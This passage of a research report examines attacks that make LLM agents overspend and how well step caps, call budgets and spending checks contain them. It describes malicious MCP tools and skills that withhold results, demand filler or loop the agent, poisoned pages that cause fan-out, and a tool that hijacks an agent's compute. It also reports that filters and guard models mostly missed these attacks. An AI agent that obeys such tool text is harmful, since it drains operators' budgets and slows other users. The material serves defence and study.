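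For each session, Zhang and colleagues divide the total input over all calls by the input of the first call. Across 243 sessions with six families of models, the highest ratio was 14,293, from a direct attack on Mistral Large. The first call is a small baseline because the researchers began each session with a prompt of just 2 to 10 tokens, so the ratio doesn't mean that the attack cost 14,293 times as much as normal use.

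A small first input makes the ratio very large without making the session more expensive. In the 50-call example, a starting input of 2,000 tokens gives a ratio of 662. Reducing it to 100 tokens lowers the total slightly, to 1.23 million tokens, but raises the ratio to 12,300. With 10,000 tokens of instructions, as in Lumer and colleagues' experiment, the total rises to 1.7 million and the ratio falls to about 170. Ordinary sessions also produce ratios well above one. With GPT-4o, the median was 36 and the maximum was 209. The dollar figures are therefore a better guide to the harm.

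The tested models, which include GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3, are well behind current ones. The billing arithmetic is the same for every model, but the number of calls varies by model and makes a large difference. Llama 3.3 ended all nine direct attacks within two turns, with an average ratio of 23. The stealth attack kept it going for longer, and the ratio averaged 386. A newer model may notice sooner that calling a tool isn't helping. But it may also be more persistent, and it probably has a larger context window to fill, so the ratios could be higher or lower.

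A smaller comparison shows that much of the damage comes from prolonging the run. Zhang and colleagues compared attacks with ordinary sessions that also had four turns and four tool calls. The direct attack cost only 25% more than ordinary work on Groq and 31% more on Mistral. The stealth attack cost no more than ordinary work on either service, probably because its returns had hardly begun to grow.

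### Keeping, dropping or compressing history

To find out how much retained tool returns add to the cost, Zhang and colleagues ran the same tasks under three policies. Depending on the policy, the host kept every earlier return in full, replaced earlier returns with a marker recording where they came from, or replaced them with short summaries of facts. Ordinary code wrote the summaries, so they required no extra model call. The experiment used two sets of 12 tasks on both Groq and Mistral, for 144 planned sessions.

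In the first set, each new return repeated all the facts gathered so far, so the agent never needed the earlier returns. Keeping them anyway raised the average cost, after caching discounts, by 21.2% to 35.9% compared with dropping or compressing them, depending on the provider and the method. In the second set, each return contained a different fact that the agent needed for its final answer. The agent completed only 2 of 12 tasks on each provider when it dropped earlier returns, but 10 on one provider and 11 on the other when it compressed them.

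The 14,293-fold ratio combines the effects of a long run, large returns and a tiny first input. In this comparison, only the treatment of history changes while the tasks and tools stay the same, so keeping the raw text explains the extra cost. That cost includes any additional calls the agent made because the text was there, since it chose its own actions under each policy. The typical difference was only about a hundredth of a cent per session, but the growth formula implies that the gap would widen in longer runs.

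Compression kept most of the usefulness of the history at a lower cost, at least on tasks designed so that ordinary code could pick out the important facts. It reduces *T* but does not limit *N*, so Zhang and colleagues combine it with four host-side checks that can block the next call.

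## Step caps and call budgets compared with security controls

Compressing an agent's history makes each call cheaper but doesn't limit the number of calls. Most agent frameworks include some kind of counter to do that. These counters are good at stopping an agent stuck in a loop, but they are less reliable against someone trying to run up the operator's bill, because they usually count something other than money and often reset to zero.

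### What the frameworks count

LangGraph is an agent-building library from the company LangChain. A developer describes the agent as a graph of *nodes*, such as one for calling the model and another for carrying out tool calls, and the library runs the nodes in rounds called *super-steps*. LangGraph raises an error if a run exceeds its *recursion limit*, which is 25 super-steps by default.

LangChain's `recursionLimit` counts super-steps rather than individual model or tool calls. In the forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, the user nirgi described a run that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls without reaching a limit of 50. A reply based on the library's source code explains that each model call takes one super-step, but all the tool calls the model requests at the same time share one, so the run had used only about 35. By the same reasoning, the default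 limit of 25 allows a simple agent 12 model calls, or only eight if the developer adds a node that runs before every model call, such as one that logs the input.

LangChain also offers limits that count model calls or individual tool calls directly. These can end the run normally and return what the agent has produced so far, whereas the recursion error loses the partial result unless the developer has arranged to save it. The forum reply recommends basing the call limits on acceptable cost and delay, and setting the recursion limit to five to ten times what any normal run needs.

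Other frameworks have similar counters. CrewAI's `max_iter` limits an agent's iterations, and `max_turns` limits turns in both AutoGen and OpenAI's Agents SDK. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), a study of overspending by agents, cites a maintainer of the OpenAI SDK who conceded that it had no good way to wind down a run that exceeds `max_turns`. Pydantic AI comes closer to a cumulative budget because it can limit a run's total tokens, but Khan reports that a multi-agent example in its documentation failed because of the example's token limit.

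Step caps were designed for runs in which the agent would never stop by itself. LangChain recommends its recursion limit for applications that aren't guaranteed to reach a stopping condition. Its help page for the error, *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, says that an infinite loop is often the cause, but that complex graphs can also reach the limit naturally. It tells developers of complex graphs to raise the limit, and gives 1,000 as an example.

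That is sensible advice for debugging, but it treats the limit as an obstacle to legitimate work. One LangChain component rejects any recursion limit below 25, on the grounds that a lower value would break valid runs. It then uses another setting or the default, so an operator who asked for a limit of 10 would get a looser one.

### What a step can cost

Suppose a cap allows 25 steps, each with one model call. If the model writes 100 tokens per call, the run produces 2,500 output tokens. If it reaches an output ceiling of 16,384 tokens on every call, the run produces 409,600. At $10 per million output tokens, the first run's output costs 2.5 cents and the second's costs $4.10, although both runs use 25 steps.

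Parallel work widens the range further. LangGraph's `Send` feature runs the same node once for every item in a list, all at the same time, and is intended for lists whose length isn't known in advance. LangChain's *How to control graph recursion limit* explains that nodes running in parallel count as a single super-step. If the manufacturer's agent used `Send` to check suppliers, and a web page gave it a list of 300 supposed suppliers, one super-step could contain 300 model calls. At 2.2 cents each, they would cost $6.60, more than the manufacturer's $5 budget for the whole run.

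Call budgets have a similar gap if they apply to each tool separately. An agent with 12 tools and a limit of 10 calls per tool can make 120 calls. The cross-tool attack that Zhang and colleagues tested could exploit this separation, but a single limit shared by all tools would catch it. Even with a shared limit, a free weather query would count the same as a $2 database query.

The counter may also miss calls or start again:

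- **Retries.** Temporal, a company whose software reruns failed work, lets developers set the number of attempts for each LangGraph node. The example in Temporal's *LangGraph integration* allows three. If a node calls the model and then fails, every attempt pays for another model call, but the graph still advances by only one step. Twelve permitted model calls could become 36.
- **Sub-agents.** An agent may delegate part of its task to another agent, which has a loop of its own. If each of 25 steps starts a sub-agent with a separate cap of 25 steps, the total can reach 650.
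- **New runs.** The forum reply to nirgi shows how to resume a stopped run from its saved state with a new limit of 200. This is useful for a person who wants the finished answer, but if the host resumes runs automatically, the original cap no longer limits anything.

### A comparison on a fixed budget

Khan measured how much these differences matter by giving several controls the same task and the same nominal budget of $0.0054. The task reproduces a LangGraph bug report in which an agent keeps retrying after an error. The step caps could not enforce a dollar amount, but Khan included them because operators use them as a substitute for a spending limit.

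Two of the other controls add up the cost after each call and block further calls once the total exceeds the budget. One is a small piece of code in the agent's program, and the other is LiteLLM, a *gateway* between applications and model providers. The last control is Khan's own library, which estimates the most a call could cost and blocks it beforehand if the budget is too small. The table shows average spending as a percentage of the budget, over ten runs in most cells.

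| Control | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, 20 super-steps | 118% | 881% (cap not reached) | 606% |
| CrewAI, 5 iterations | 80% (cap not reached) | 1,395% (cap not reached) | No run completed |
| AutoGen, 4 turns | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| Cost check after each call, in the program | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| Cost check after each call, LiteLLM | 105% | 168% | 113% |
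| Khan's library, check before each call | 12% | 0% | 34% |

The 1,395% figure is total spending as a share of the budget, so CrewAI spent about 14 times its budget, or 7.5 cents. Its cap didn't malfunction, because the agent spent that much and still finished within five iterations. AutoGen's results show the mismatch between turns and money more directly, because the same four-turn limit stopped the agent after about 0.17 cents on GPT-4o mini and 4.9 cents on Claude Haiku, a 28-fold difference.

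The controls that checked cost after each call allowed one call too many. This looks serious here only because a single call could use most of the small budget. In the earlier stock check, with a $5 budget and calls of 30 cents each, a check after each call would stop the agent after the seventeenth call, at $5.10. If the agent makes only one call at a time, the excess is at most the price of one call.

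Khan's library never exceeded the budget, but on Claude Haiku it refused the first call, so the agent did no work. Khan's Python version, which had a cruder estimate, used 168% of the budget on Claude Haiku and 153% on Llama. Checking beforehand therefore keeps an agent within budget only if the estimate is high enough.

In a second test, with Claude Sonnet 4 and a budget of two cents, all five alternatives overspent in each of their 30 runs, while Khan's library never did. The settings made the runs nearly identical, so Khan accepts that each set of 30 is closer to one observation. Khan also designed the winning library and chose the test. The difference between the methods is still convincing, because it follows from what each control counts and when it checks.

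CrewAI's result on Llama is missing for a different reason. The model sometimes produced tool calls in an invalid format, and those runs ended in errors when CrewAI's internal retries ran out before the iteration counter reached its limit. With a higher retry limit, the agent could have kept running up charges for failed attempts that `max_iter` didn't count.

### When a cap is a security control

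A cap can protect money from an attacker if it meets six conditions. It must count the scarce resource, cover every route to that resource, and keep its count through retries and restarts. The host must check the cap before spending, and the cap must stop the run safely. It must also be stored where neither the agent nor anything the agent reads can change it. The table covers the four conditions that depend mainly on the type of cap.

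| Condition | Step cap | Call budget | Token limit for a run | Cost check after each call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the scarce resource | No | Only if calls have similar prices | Roughly, as token prices differ | Yes |
| Covers every route | Can miss parallel calls and retries | Can miss tools outside the budget | Misses tool fees | Only if all spending passes through it |
| Keeps its count | Usually restarts with each run | Usually restarts with each run | Restarts with each run | Yes, if it belongs to an account or access key |
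| Checked before spending | Yes | Yes | Usually not, as the provider reports usage afterwards | No |

None of the four meets every condition. Step caps and call budgets do well on timing, since the host can count each step before running it. The cost of the next call isn't known in advance, so a spending limit has to rely on an estimate of the maximum. Agents that share a spending limit can also exceed it if two of them pass the same check before either has paid.

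Hosts store the cap in different places. A sentence in the model's instructions, such as "use at most five searches", does not enforce a cap, because text from a web page can cause the model to exceed it. LangGraph's recursion limit is safer because ordinary software enforces it. The caller can set it for each run, and *Best practices for parallel nodes (fanouts)*, another forum thread, quotes source code that reads the default from an environment variable, a setting on the host's machine. But an agent with permission to run commands on that machine might be able to change the setting before the next run. People can also undermine a limit, for example if an organisation lets any member raise it.

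Operators also need to check that the limit they chose is the one in force. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, another LangChain user, rkauf, describes setting a limit of 100 that worked on a local machine, but the deployed agent still stopped at 25. The user noticed immediately because the limit was stricter than intended. If a deployment had applied a looser limit instead, nobody might have noticed until the bill arrived.

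A safe stop leaves nothing dangerous or half finished. For the stock check, an error message and a partial list of suppliers would be enough. If the agent could also place orders, the host might stop it after it ordered from a new supplier but before it cancelled the old order, and the manufacturer would pay for the parts twice. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* describes a counter of remaining steps, which lets the program finish early and return its results. An operator can use such a counter to reserve the last few steps for cancelling orders or saving work.

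### The case for a crude cap

A step cap does limit the cost of a run if every step has a maximum cost. Let *S* be the maximum number of steps, *a* the maximum number of attempts at each step, *m* the most one model call can cost, *k* the maximum number of tool calls per step and *t* the most one tool call can cost. Without sub-agents, the run can cost at most

$$C_{\max} = S \times a \times (m + k\,t)$$

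Suppose the manufacturer limits each model call to 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, so that a call costs at most 6 cents. It also allows three tool calls per step, at no more than a cent each. With 25 steps and two attempts at each, the run can't cost more than $4.50, so it stays within the $5 budget even if the host doesn't track spending.

A step cap requires the host to store only a few whole numbers, and it doesn't depend on the provider's usage reports, which can be wrong. Khan cites four Pydantic AI bug reports about missing or inaccurate usage information. A spending limit based on those figures could let an agent continue long after it had spent its budget, but a step cap would still end the run.

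Step caps also limit the number of calls, which affects cost more than any other variable. Without caching, a cap of 25 calls would have cut the input cost of the earlier 50-call run from $2.65 to $0.70.

This approach depends on every per-step limit being tight. If the manufacturer returns to its earlier per-call limits, which allow a model call to cost 50 cents, the maximum cost of the same run rises to $26.50. Tight limits also cut off some legitimate work. The formula covers only one run, so the operator still has to limit how many runs can start. A step cap therefore suits a short, uniform task such as a stock check. For an agent whose steps vary widely in cost, it works better as a backup to a spending limit, in case the accounting fails.

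### How limits fail in practice

Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases of overspending from 2023 to 2026 from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects. The largest loss, reported by a single user, was about $2,150. A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days because the agent repeatedly compacted the conversation. Another 47 entries document related problems. In most of these, a maintainer acknowledged that a limit was missing or a user asked for one.

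Khan sorted all 110 entries by cause:

| Cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Missing or misleading cost information | 22 |
| Growing context | 13 |
| Growing storage | 13 |
| Missing or broken budget features | 12 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 |
| Settings silently dropped before they reached the provider | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

In many of these entries, a limit existed but didn't work as its users expected. Of the broken budget features, one stopped working after an update, one ran only when the agent retrieved something from memory, and one didn't count the tokens in the prompt. In the Mastra framework, a token limiter did not run on every turn of the agent's loop. Another Mastra user found that a component for observing the agent had sent up to 2 million tokens to a model in a single call. A cap on the agent's own steps might well have missed those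 tokens, because the component ran outside the agent's main loop.

The causes are less certain than they appear from the counts. A second person classified the entries independently, and agreement on the cause was only moderate, at 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some entries fit more than one category, such as a retry loop that continued because the framework ignored the user's retry setting. Agreement was much higher, at 0.84, on whether an entry was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's comment or a feature request. However, Khan used a separate grouping to count the 63 confirmed cases, so the 0.84 score doesn't directly validate that count.

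The catalogue shows that overspending recurs across independently developed projects, but not how often it happens. Khan selected projects with at least 1,000 stars on GitHub, the code-hosting site, that offered a budget setting or had an issue whose title mentioned excessive cost. Khan then searched for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". The catalogue omits commercial products with private issue trackers and projects in languages other than English. As a partial check, Khan examined 20 popular projects chosen without the cost-related filter and found relevant issues in 12 of them. However, only one person classified these issues, often reading no more than the title and the first comment.

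Khan found no case in which a framework prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. This is weak evidence of how often limits work, because people rarely file a bug report when a limit has saved them money. The cases were also accidents, but an attacker could look for the same faults deliberately and would need only one that the operator had not fixed.

### Limits in public MCP servers

Zhang and colleagues searched the code of 3,830 public repositories containing MCP servers or the programs that carry MCP messages, as it stood at the end of March 2026. They looked for text patterns that suggested four kinds of safeguard: limits on tokens, on the rate of use, on turns or tool calls, and on spending. Only 71 repositories, or 1.9%, contained any of them. Of these, 67 had one kind, four had two or three, and none had all four.

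Zhang and colleagues manually checked a sample of 20 positive and 20 negative classifications and confirmed all of them. They also examined 80 repositories without a recorded safeguard and found three that controlled the pace of requests, but judged these controls too generic to count. A less strict definition would give a somewhat higher figure.

A keyword search like this can't show how a program behaves. It can miss a limit with an unusual name, or count a setting that the program never enforces. Zhang and colleagues searched only Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go files and excluded code from outside libraries, so they would miss a limit supplied by a library. They would also miss one that the operator had set in a gateway or a cloud provider's control panel.

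The choice of repositories matters even more, because Zhang and colleagues scanned MCP servers but not hosts. A server usually sees only the requests that reach it, so spending limits belong mainly in the host, as they argue. Their result therefore doesn't show that 98% of agents run without limits. A server can still restrict how much text it returns and how often one client may call it, but few of these repositories appear to do either. This means a host's operator can't rely on the servers to keep an agent's costs down.

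## Malicious tools that make an agent overspend

An operator who connects an agent to someone else's MCP server depends on that person's honesty. An attacker who runs a tool can make an agent spend far more than a task needs just by changing the text that comes with the tool. The author of a *skill*, a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, has similar influence.

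### Why agents follow a tool's text

An agent knows a tool mostly through its description and the text it returns, including progress notices and error messages. If a supplier's stock-lookup tool returns a notice that the search is incomplete and needs another call, calling again is reasonable, because legitimate tools routinely return such notices. The agent usually can't see the code on a remote server, so it can't check whether the extra call is necessary.

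*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describes an attack in which a database tool's description required a follow-up step that cancelled the connection the agent had just opened. The agent followed the description, failed, rewrote its code and failed again, and never ran the user's query. In a related attack in *MCPXKIT* (2025), a tool's description presents memory-intensive commands as security checks that must run first.

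An agent reads a skill's short summary to decide whether it suits the task, then loads the full text and follows it as the procedure, so the skill's instructions can shape the whole job. A malicious skill can require extra rounds of checking, which can look like diligence.

### Withholding the result

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who runs an MCP server and wants the agent to write as many output tokens as possible while still completing the user's task. The attacker's server keeps the original tool's function names and final result, and changes only the descriptions and messages that the agent reads.

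The server withholds the result until the agent has completed a series of calls. Each call must include a long filler sequence, which the model has to write out token by token. If the sequence is complete, the server returns a progress notice and the agent moves on to the next call. If the model has abbreviated it, the server returns an error and the agent has to repeat the call. After the last call, the server returns the result that a benign server would have returned at the start.

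Some agents skip steps or shorten the sequences, so Zhou and colleagues automated the wording of the server's text. They used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of variants and concentrates its trials on the promising branches. Each branch adds one small edit to the text, and the target agent then tries the result. They searched first for text that makes the agent complete all the calls in order, then for text that makes it write the sequences in full. With Qwen 3 on one set of queries, a handwritten version produced 37,425 output tokens and succeeded 51.3% of the time. After the search, these figures rose to 65,273 tokens and 80.5%.

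The main test used 261 queries from ToolBench and about 200 from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), two collections of tasks for testing tool use. The table shows average output tokens per query with the honest and malicious servers.

| Model | ToolBench, honest | ToolBench, malicious | Factor | BFCL, honest | BFCL, malicious | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 260 | 81,830 | 315 | 195 | 77,052 | 395 |
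| Qwen 3 32B | 638 | 65,273 | 102 | 770 | 67,585 | 88 |
| GLM | 634 | 63,694 | 100 | 389 | 67,656 | 174 |
| Mistral Large | 127 | 61,354 | 483 | 87 | 57,255 | 658 |
| Llama-DeepSeek 70B | 197 | 65,546 | 333 | 157 | 68,464 | 436 |
| Seed 32B | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 | 950 | 90,298 | 95 |

Mistral Large's 658-fold increase, the headline result, is so high because the model's normal answers are short. It wrote fewer tokens in that test than any other model did under attack. At $10 per million output tokens, Llama's 81,830 tokens cost about 82 cents, compared with a quarter of a cent normally.

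Llama's success rate on ToolBench queries fell only slightly, from 98.1% normally to 96.2%. Other models lost more. Llama-DeepSeek's success rate on BFCL fell from 95.4% to 76.3%, a drop an attentive operator might notice.

### Why output ceilings and correct answers don't help

Zhou and colleagues capped each model reply at 16,384 output tokens, so an attack confined to one reply can't exceed that number. OverThink, an earlier attack that plants a demanding decoy problem in material the model reads, averaged at most 13,053 tokens in their tests. But the cap resets at every turn, so an attack that lasts *n* turns can produce up to *n* × 16,384 tokens. Six turns allow 98,304 tokens, and Seed's 90,298 is close to that limit.

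Checking the final answer does not reveal a successful attack. If a supplier's stock tool were hostile, the manufacturer's agent would still report the genuine stock figure to the buyer, but after many calls instead of one. Only the record of intermediate calls, the delay and the bill would be different.

A company that runs the model on its own hardware also uses more energy and loses capacity. With Llama on ToolBench, the attack raised energy use from 5.63 to 3,159 watt-hours, a 561-fold increase. It also took up more of the *key-value cache*, the GPU memory that holds intermediate results for each token in the context. Ordinary queries typically occupied less than 1% of the cache, but attacked ones occupied 35% to 74%. This left less room for other users, whose tasks on the same hardware ran 35% to 66% slower, measured in tokens per second.

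### What filters and monitors caught

Zhou and colleagues tested a filter based on *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. They set the threshold at the highest score among ordinary tool descriptions, which was 39 to 94 depending on the scoring model. The attack scored only 11 to 15, well within the range of ordinary documentation, so the filter would not flag it.

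They also prompted the agent's own model to consider whether to abort, and gave the full record of each run to two safety models, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3. Each of these monitors flagged less than 3% of the attacks, although they frequently caught OverThink. The safety models screen for harmful content, and long filler text isn't harmful in that sense. Limits on total tokens and tool calls bounded the cost, but the attack used as much of each allowance as it could.

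A tool can keep an agent busy without returning anything false. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) considers a software company that sells an agent by subscription and lets customers add their own tools. A malicious customer adds a tool that reports whether a background process, such as synchronising a staff directory, has finished. The customer then gives the agent an ordinary task and asks it to confirm that the process is complete. The process never finishes while other updates keep arriving, so the agent keeps checking at the software company's expense.

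This attack needs both the added tool and a matching request. In one test with a limit of 40 turns, the agent made 40 tool calls when it had both. With the original request, it made four calls and never used the added tool. With the tool and the matching request but no new updates, it made five. A reviewer who examines the tool and the request separately therefore has little to object to. Five scanners flagged none of the 22 tools that Yu and colleagues submitted, and the most sensitive research detector flagged six.

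Those repeated checks may not be useless, since the customer did ask for confirmation. An ordinary program would probably wait between checks or give up after a few minutes, whereas each of the agent's checks added the cost of a new model call.

### Tools that send the agent in circles

In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) produced large increases with 14 simple tools they wrote for three servers, without searching for the best wording. One group of tools requires repeated confirmation text, and another leads the agent through analysis, checking and refinement, then back to the start. The rest add side tasks, such as listing unusual cases. Each call follows reasonably from the previous tool's output, but the chain eventually returns to a tool the agent has already used.

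The researchers added these tools to 44 ordinary ones in Qwen-Code, a coding agent, and ran it on seven programming problems. With the model MiniMax-M2, average token use rose 142-fold, from 45,900 to 6.5 million, and average running time rose from 82 seconds to almost 38 minutes. Some runs continued until they exhausted their computing budget and never produced an answer. In a simpler agent with 100 ordinary tools, the largest increase was 14.6-fold.

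Adding ordinary tools did not weaken the attack. With GLM-4.7 on a set of science questions, the malicious tools increased token use by a factor of 6.1 on their own and 10.8 when the agent also had the 100 ordinary tools. Lee and colleagues suggest that ordinary calls between the malicious ones make the loop harder to recognise.

The factor still reached 15.4 with NoWait, a technique that stops a model from writing words such as "wait" and "verify", which tend to prolong its reasoning. NoWait shortens the reasoning in each step, but the malicious tools increase the number of steps.

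Lee and colleagues did not try to preserve the agent's answers, so their attack can be easier to notice than Zhou and colleagues'. Most models answered the science questions about as well as before, but GLM-4.7's success rate on short programming tasks fell from 41% to 9%.

### Malicious skills in working agents

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) put a staged verification procedure like Zhou and colleagues' into a skill for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. They tested it in a full installation connected to paid model services, not a simulator. The table compares an ordinary request with the attack at its longest setting, as reported in the November 2026 version of the paper.

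| Model | Input tokens, ordinary | Input tokens, attacked | Factor | Cost, ordinary | Cost, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | 16.4 | $0.02 | $0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 | 2.9 | $0.008 | $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 | 5.1 | $0.19 | $1.01 |

These agents could write scripts, which largely defeated the attempt to inflate their output. Gemini used a script to generate the thousands of filler tokens and produced only 1,273 output tokens in total. When each stage was changed to depend on a value from the previous one, DeepSeek updated its script. Most of the remaining cost came from rereading the growing history on every turn. About nine-tenths of Gemini's input came from the cache, and the dollar figures don't include caching discounts, so the real bills would have been lower.

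Claude's run cost the most and did not return the expected result. Checking the answer would have exposed that attack, but only after the user had paid for the run. Users might also notice an attack in progress if they run the agent in a chat window that shows the repeated tool calls, but a scheduled overnight run may show nothing until someone reads the logs.

In *SkillBloat*, Zheng and Chen (2026) rewrote 50 existing skills for coding agents. For each skill they tried 15 kinds of extra work, such as detailed reports or repeated quality checks, then had a language model refine the most expensive version over five rounds. The most effective version of each skill increased total tokens by an average of 5.4 to 10.1 times, depending on the agent and model. In one case, sorting entries in a meditation log went from three commands and no file edits to 28 commands and ten edits, and the cost rose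 from $0.21 to $5.41.

With GPT-5.5, the cost of a task rose by an average factor of 6.0, but the total cost of all 50 tasks rose only about 3.5 times, from $133 to $464, presumably because the largest factors tended to occur on cheap tasks. Zheng and Chen also reused ten poisoned skills on new inputs, where they kept 92% of their original factor on average, so an attacker would not have to tailor a skill to each victim's files.

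### Getting the agent to do the attacker's work

*LeechHijack* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that diverts an agent's computing to the attacker's tasks. The tool performs its advertised function but sometimes returns an unrelated task instead of the result. The agent solves this task as if it were part of the user's request and sends the answer in its next call to the tool. The tool passes the answer to the attacker, then returns the real result, which it had stored.

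The researchers used multiple-choice exam questions as the work the attacker wanted done. Agents running DeepSeek-V3.1 answered an average of 77.25% correctly, compared with the model's published score of 87.1%. Agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash answered only 43.6% correctly, about half that model's published score, so the value of the stolen computing varied widely between models.

Each extra task used about 18.62% as many tokens as an ordinary request. This low figure helps the attacker, who wants to keep using the victim's agent unnoticed. Token use varies so much between ordinary runs that an attacker could insert up to eight extra tasks into some web-browsing runs without pushing usage outside the normal range.

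Two security scanners failed to detect the malicious code. One raised a single warning, about arithmetic symbols in the tool's description, and the other gave the same results for the malicious and original tools. Zhang, Wang and colleagues then had a language model read the record of each run. When they asked it to look specifically for a hidden attack, it caught at best 96% of attacks, with 5% false alarms, but on a more complex agent it caught fewer than 40%. When they asked it to look for any unnecessary work, it caught nearly every attack but also flagged about four-fifths of ordinary runs. The second result is relevant to every attack in this section, because ordinary agents do a lot of work that looks unnecessary afterwards.

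### Getting the tool installed and chosen

All these attacks require someone to install the tool or skill and the agent to use it. Installation is realistic, since Lee and colleagues report that malicious MCP packages have already appeared on npm, a public library of software packages. An attacker could also run an honest tool until many people rely on it, then change it to return extra tasks.

After a malicious tool is installed, the agent still has to choose it over other tools. *MCP-DPT* (2026) describes servers that exaggerate a tool's usefulness or claim premium status to attract calls. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated the writing of such descriptions in *A2M*, and their agents called the malicious tool 93.6% of the time on average across four kinds of attack. One attack raised token costs to 32.4 times the normal level. They tuned and tested the descriptions on the same model,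 GLM-4.6, so the call rate may be lower with other models.

Zhou and colleagues discarded queries that did not reliably lead the agent to call a tool, so their factors describe resource use once an agent uses a malicious tool, not how often an agent would use one.

### Why the factors can't be ranked

The table shows what each factor measures.

| Study | Setting | What it counts | Baseline | Factor |
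|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Simulated agents with one tool | Output tokens | Same queries, honest server | 66 to 658 |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen-Code, 14 malicious tools | Total tokens | Same problems, ordinary tools only | 5.5 to 142 |
| Yu and colleagues | Mostly business tasks, malicious tool and request | Tool calls or requests to other software | Same task without the attack | 1.4 to 94 |
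| Li and colleagues | Agents choosing among MCP tools | Weighted token cost | Benign run | 32.4 |
| Dong and colleagues | OpenClaw, malicious skill | Input tokens | Comparable ordinary request | 2.7 to 16.4 |
| Zheng and Chen | Coding agents, rewritten skills | Total tokens | Same task, original skill | 5.4 to 10.1 (averages) |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Several agents, one extra task | Total tokens | Ordinary request | About 1.19 |

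The 658-fold increase is in output tokens and the 16-fold increase is in input tokens, which have different prices. The baselines also range from a query that needs 87 output tokens to a programming problem that uses tens of thousands of tokens in total. The last row adds the cost of only one extra task to an ordinary request, but a tool can insert several.

The reported factors also depend on how they are calculated. Lee and colleagues' factor of 142 is MiniMax-M2's average use under attack divided by its average normal use. Averaging the separate factors for the seven problems would have given 303. Zheng and Chen report the most expensive of about 20 attempts per skill, so a typical attempt would have a lower factor.

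Some factors mostly reflect the experiment's limits. In Yu and colleagues' study, the same model on the same business task had a factor of 10 with a limit of 40 turns and a factor of 40 with a limit of 200 turns. The model reached the limit both times, so a higher limit might have produced a larger factor.

Yu and colleagues also ran several attacks under the same conditions. Li and colleagues' attack, which had a factor of 32.4 in its own paper, increased tool calls by only 1.17 to 1.5 times. The two results are not directly comparable, because Yu and colleagues adapted only the part that manipulates tool returns, used different tasks and counted calls instead of token costs. They also designed the attack that performed best in their comparison. An operator estimating the potential loss would do better to calculate the most that one run could cost under the limits in force.

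### Newer models

The largest overspending factors come from older models, often in simplified settings. Zhou and colleagues used a simulator that returned placeholder results, and their agents could not use scripts to get around the filler. Lee and colleagues tested only models with publicly available weights, partly because attacking commercial services could violate their terms of use.

There is some evidence that stronger models are harder to exploit. Zheng and Chen found an average factor of 6.0 for GPT-5.5, compared with 10.1 for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, and a similar gap between two GLM models. Across five sets of business tasks, Yu and colleagues found an average of 4.1 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 19.3 for the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B.

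But Sonnet 5 also had the largest proportional increase in Yu and colleagues' study. On AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, its median number of app requests rose from 29 to about 2,720, and it still passed the checks on the original task. One piece of code can send many requests, so the model bill may have risen much less, but if the apps charged per request, their fees would have risen about 94-fold.

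## Overspending caused by poisoned content, false errors and delegated tasks

An attacker can make an agent overspend without controlling any of its tools. Even an uncompromised search engine or file reader returns whatever the page or document contains, so anyone who can edit a web page or send an invoice can influence what the agent does next. Even when there is no attacker, a corrupted record or a loop without a limit can cause the same overspending.

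### Content that keeps supplying more to investigate

Research agents often have instructions to follow up related items. Suppose the manufacturer's agent looks up a part and finds a page that lists five related suppliers. It looks up each of them, and each of their pages lists five more. Security researchers call this *fan-out*. If every page lists *b* new items and the agent follows them to a depth of *d* levels, the number of lookups is

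$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = \frac{b^{d+1} - 1}{b - 1}$$

With five items per page and lookups at two cents each, three levels take 156 lookups ($3.12) and four levels take 781 ($15.62). A depth limit alone doesn't help much, because the attacker decides how many items a page lists. With 300 per page, even two levels take 90,301 lookups. A check for repeated calls doesn't help either, since every lookup concerns a different supplier. A call budget for the whole run would stop the agent in all these cases.

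In a September 2026 simulation, Forcepoint used a research agent with no recursion limit and no call budget. SC Media reports that a poisoned source led the agent to make 500 tool calls, at a simulated cost of $10. Another version with a call budget, a recursion depth limit and a circuit breaker that stopped the run when it detected excessive fan-out made one call and spent two cents.

Both totals largely reflect the 500-call stop and the price of two cents per call that Forcepoint chose for the demonstration. Forcepoint used a simulated lookup instead of a live website and had seen no real case of this scenario. The simulation shows how the mechanism works, but it doesn't measure how much money the limits would save. It also doesn't show whether the protected agent could still do useful research, because that agent stopped after a single call.

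The flat price probably understates the cost of 500 real calls. If the input starts at 2,000 tokens and each result adds 1,000 more, the agent would process about 126 million input tokens, which cost roughly $250 at $2 per million without caching. Forcepoint's Jyotika Singh expects that removing the 500-call stop could raise the cost by orders of magnitude.

Fan-out can also happen by accident. A web calendar may link to the next month on every page, and an agent that follows all of these links will never run out of pages. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* reports Forcepoint's warning that a badly configured automation or a long session is enough to cause runaway costs.

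### Errors that invite another attempt

Retrying makes sense after a temporary fault, such as a busy server, but not after a permanent one, such as a damaged file. An agent often can't tell the difference because it sees only a short error message. An attacker could send a document that the agent's software can't read, or publish a page that imitates a temporary error. The tool accurately reports what it found, and the agent tries again.

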